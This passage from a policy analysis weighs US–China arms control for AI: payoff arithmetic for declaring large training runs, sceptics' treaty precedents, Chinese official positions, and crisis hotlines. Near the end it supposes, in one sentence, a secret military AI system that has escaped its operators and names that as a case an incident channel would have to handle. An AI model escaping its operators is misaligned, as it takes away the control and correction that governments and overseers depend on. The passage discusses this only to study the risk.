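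Whether two states would want such an agreement depends on how likely each thinks it is to train an important new model first. Suppose secrecy is worth 10 to the country that does so, surprise costs the other country 30 in emergency spending, and a declaration removes both the gain and the cost. A country that expects to be first half the time gives up 5 on average (½ × 10) and saves 15 (½ × 30), so it should sign. A country that expects to be first nine times in ten gives up 9 and saves 3, so it should refuse. A country that expects to be first three times in four would break even.

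If a secret lead could become permanent, the winner would gain another 100 and the loser would lose another 100. The break-even point would then fall to 54 per cent (130 ÷ 240), and a country with even a modest lead would refuse. Daley likewise thinks reciprocal warning makes sense only if neither side expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly.

Trump's public statements suggest that he does expect this. *Bessent* (Frudd 2026) reports that after the Shenzhen summit he said the United States was leading "by a lot" and that "whoever wins SI wins". If he believes both statements, he has little reason to accept even a declaration rule. But the lead may be smaller than he thinks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and ChinaTalk estimates that the gap is a matter of months.

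### The sceptics and their precedents

*AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the R Street Institute, a free-market research group in Washington, supports talks but advises the United States against signing any agreement. It argues that formal limits would constrain only the party that honours them. It cites as precedents the Washington Naval Treaty, which Japan left openly, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated while remaining a party. It adds that AI has no measure equivalent to naval tonnage, and that nobody can tell a lawful research programme from a forbidden one.

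In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control for two reasons. They say it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts and officials will make American companies comply. They also say it is behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They compare the cheating they expect with Germany's conduct under the Versailles treaty and the Soviet Union's in the Cold War.

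The naval precedent is weak support for R Street's argument. R Street says the treaty reorganized the competition in favour of the country that left. But the years of restraint did not give Japan a lasting lead, since the American battle fleet was still ahead in the early 1930s and the United States later built far more ships. The cruiser race would be better evidence for the sceptics, because it shows that limits on battleships shifted competition to another class of ship.

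Sceptics have a much better case in the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated, as they expect China to violate a limit on AI. But the convention had no inspectors, so the violation is evidence against trusting a government's promise and less so against a limit with inspectors in the data centres. The convention also required little of the United States, which had already given up these weapons, whereas a limit on training would make it stop something it is doing now and wants to continue.

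Inspectors under the Treaty of Versailles found many of the violations, but the response to them failed, which Dodge and Hochberg themselves attribute to a lack of political will. No proposal for AI has a convincing answer to Iklé's old question of what follows detection. The victors had also imposed the treaty's terms on a defeated country, whereas the United States and China would have to agree on theirs.

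The Soviet Union had a mixed record on nuclear treaties. It built the Krasnoyarsk radar in violation of the ABM Treaty, but it also let American inspectors watch it destroy the missiles that the INF Treaty banned.

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that a ceiling makes no sense for a general technology, since one model can write a legal brief, draft a fraudulent email and help design a protein with no visible change for an inspector to find. That is a good objection to limits on how people use a model. It is weaker against a limit on training, because inspectors can count the chips needed for a large run. (According to a footnote, an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the section in which this argument appears, working from ideas developed in conversation with one of the authors.)

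Their point about catching up is harder to answer, and it would hold even if China never cheated. If no training run could use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the leading American developers could not use their sixteenfold advantage in compute to do larger runs than their Chinese rivals. The extra chips would still help with research and running models for customers, but the United States would give up a large part of its advantage in training, while China would give up very little. Daley's declaration rule avoids this loss because it lets the leader continue with larger runs.

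Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China chips, chip-making tools, cloud services and trained people. They cite estimates that Western control of these inputs could last five to ten years. Their examples of gaps in the current controls include three men charged in Singapore over servers containing Nvidia chips, and Chinese institutions seeking to rent restricted chips through cloud services. Stricter enforcement would need the same register of chips that a treaty would need.

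### What Chinese officials and experts want

Chinese statements in 2026 give little evidence that Beijing was pressing for a ceiling on training compute. After the September summit, the government said the two countries could exchange views on risks, prevent misuse together and keep AI under human control. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it warned that the technology could deepen miscalculation and escalate conflicts. In its latest five-year plan, it calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. It did not propose a limit on training compute in any of these texts.

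In May a centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and thought Trump's visit to Beijing had made discussion of the subject more practical. State media and commentators doubted American motives, according to Asia Times (2026). Before the September summit, they said Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American controls whatever the talks produced, and thought these would push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient.

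Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, said after Shenzhen that the United States seemed to want to keep its technological advantage while both countries managed the risks together. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports his view alongside a complaint that three-way nuclear talks would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two.

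The same objection could apply to AI, depending on what the limit counted. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would preserve the American lead, so Chinese negotiators would have good reason to reject it. American negotiators would have the stronger reason to refuse an equal ceiling on single training runs, which would favour China. At the Washington naval conference, Japan accepted an unequal ratio in return for a promise about Pacific bases. In public, Chinese officials have asked mainly for an end to chip controls, which the American government has been tightening.

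### Hotlines, and talks under pressure

Many people who doubt that a treaty is possible still want an incident channel. War on the Rocks (2026) classifies the September agreement as a set of *confidence-building measures*, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate in a crisis. Such measures don't limit weapons, so they give nobody a reason to shift their efforts elsewhere.

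The standard example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. American leaders used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 the two navies also agreed on rules for avoiding dangerous encounters at sea. A 1987 agreement added permanent centres for exchanging messages on nuclear risks, and in 2013 these centres began handling cyber incidents too. Obama used this system in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

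AI could cause crises of the same kind. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report written by AI nearly led to a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. In such a case, a quick way for the two governments to ask each other what was happening could be valuable, even if they agreed on nothing else.

However, confidence-building measures are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had promised other European states. An incident channel also works only if the government with the problem wants to report it. To report that a secret military system had escaped its operators, a country would have to admit that the system existed. Triolo therefore thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects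 the channel to deal with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

Bessent combines talks with pressure. He says American companies must stay ahead because their models are the best defence against dangerous Chinese ones, and that agreeing to keep humans in charge of military operations has nothing to do with that competition. Trump and Xi met even though the chip rule took effect on the day of their summit. China's commerce ministry said the new restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened unspecified countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. So far the pressure has not ended the talks or produced a limit on AI. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese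 scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), thinks Beijing's aim all along was to keep talking.

The pressure may also make a later limit harder to verify. The IFP had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from data centres rented abroad, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Rented chips are comparatively easy to check because they are in countries that might cooperate and belong to companies that keep records. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that China is already ordering few of the Nvidia chips it can still buy while it builds its own supply. If the new rule works and Chinese factories can replace the lost computing power, more of that computing will take place inside China on Chinese chips, and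 inspectors could count those chips only with Beijing's permission.
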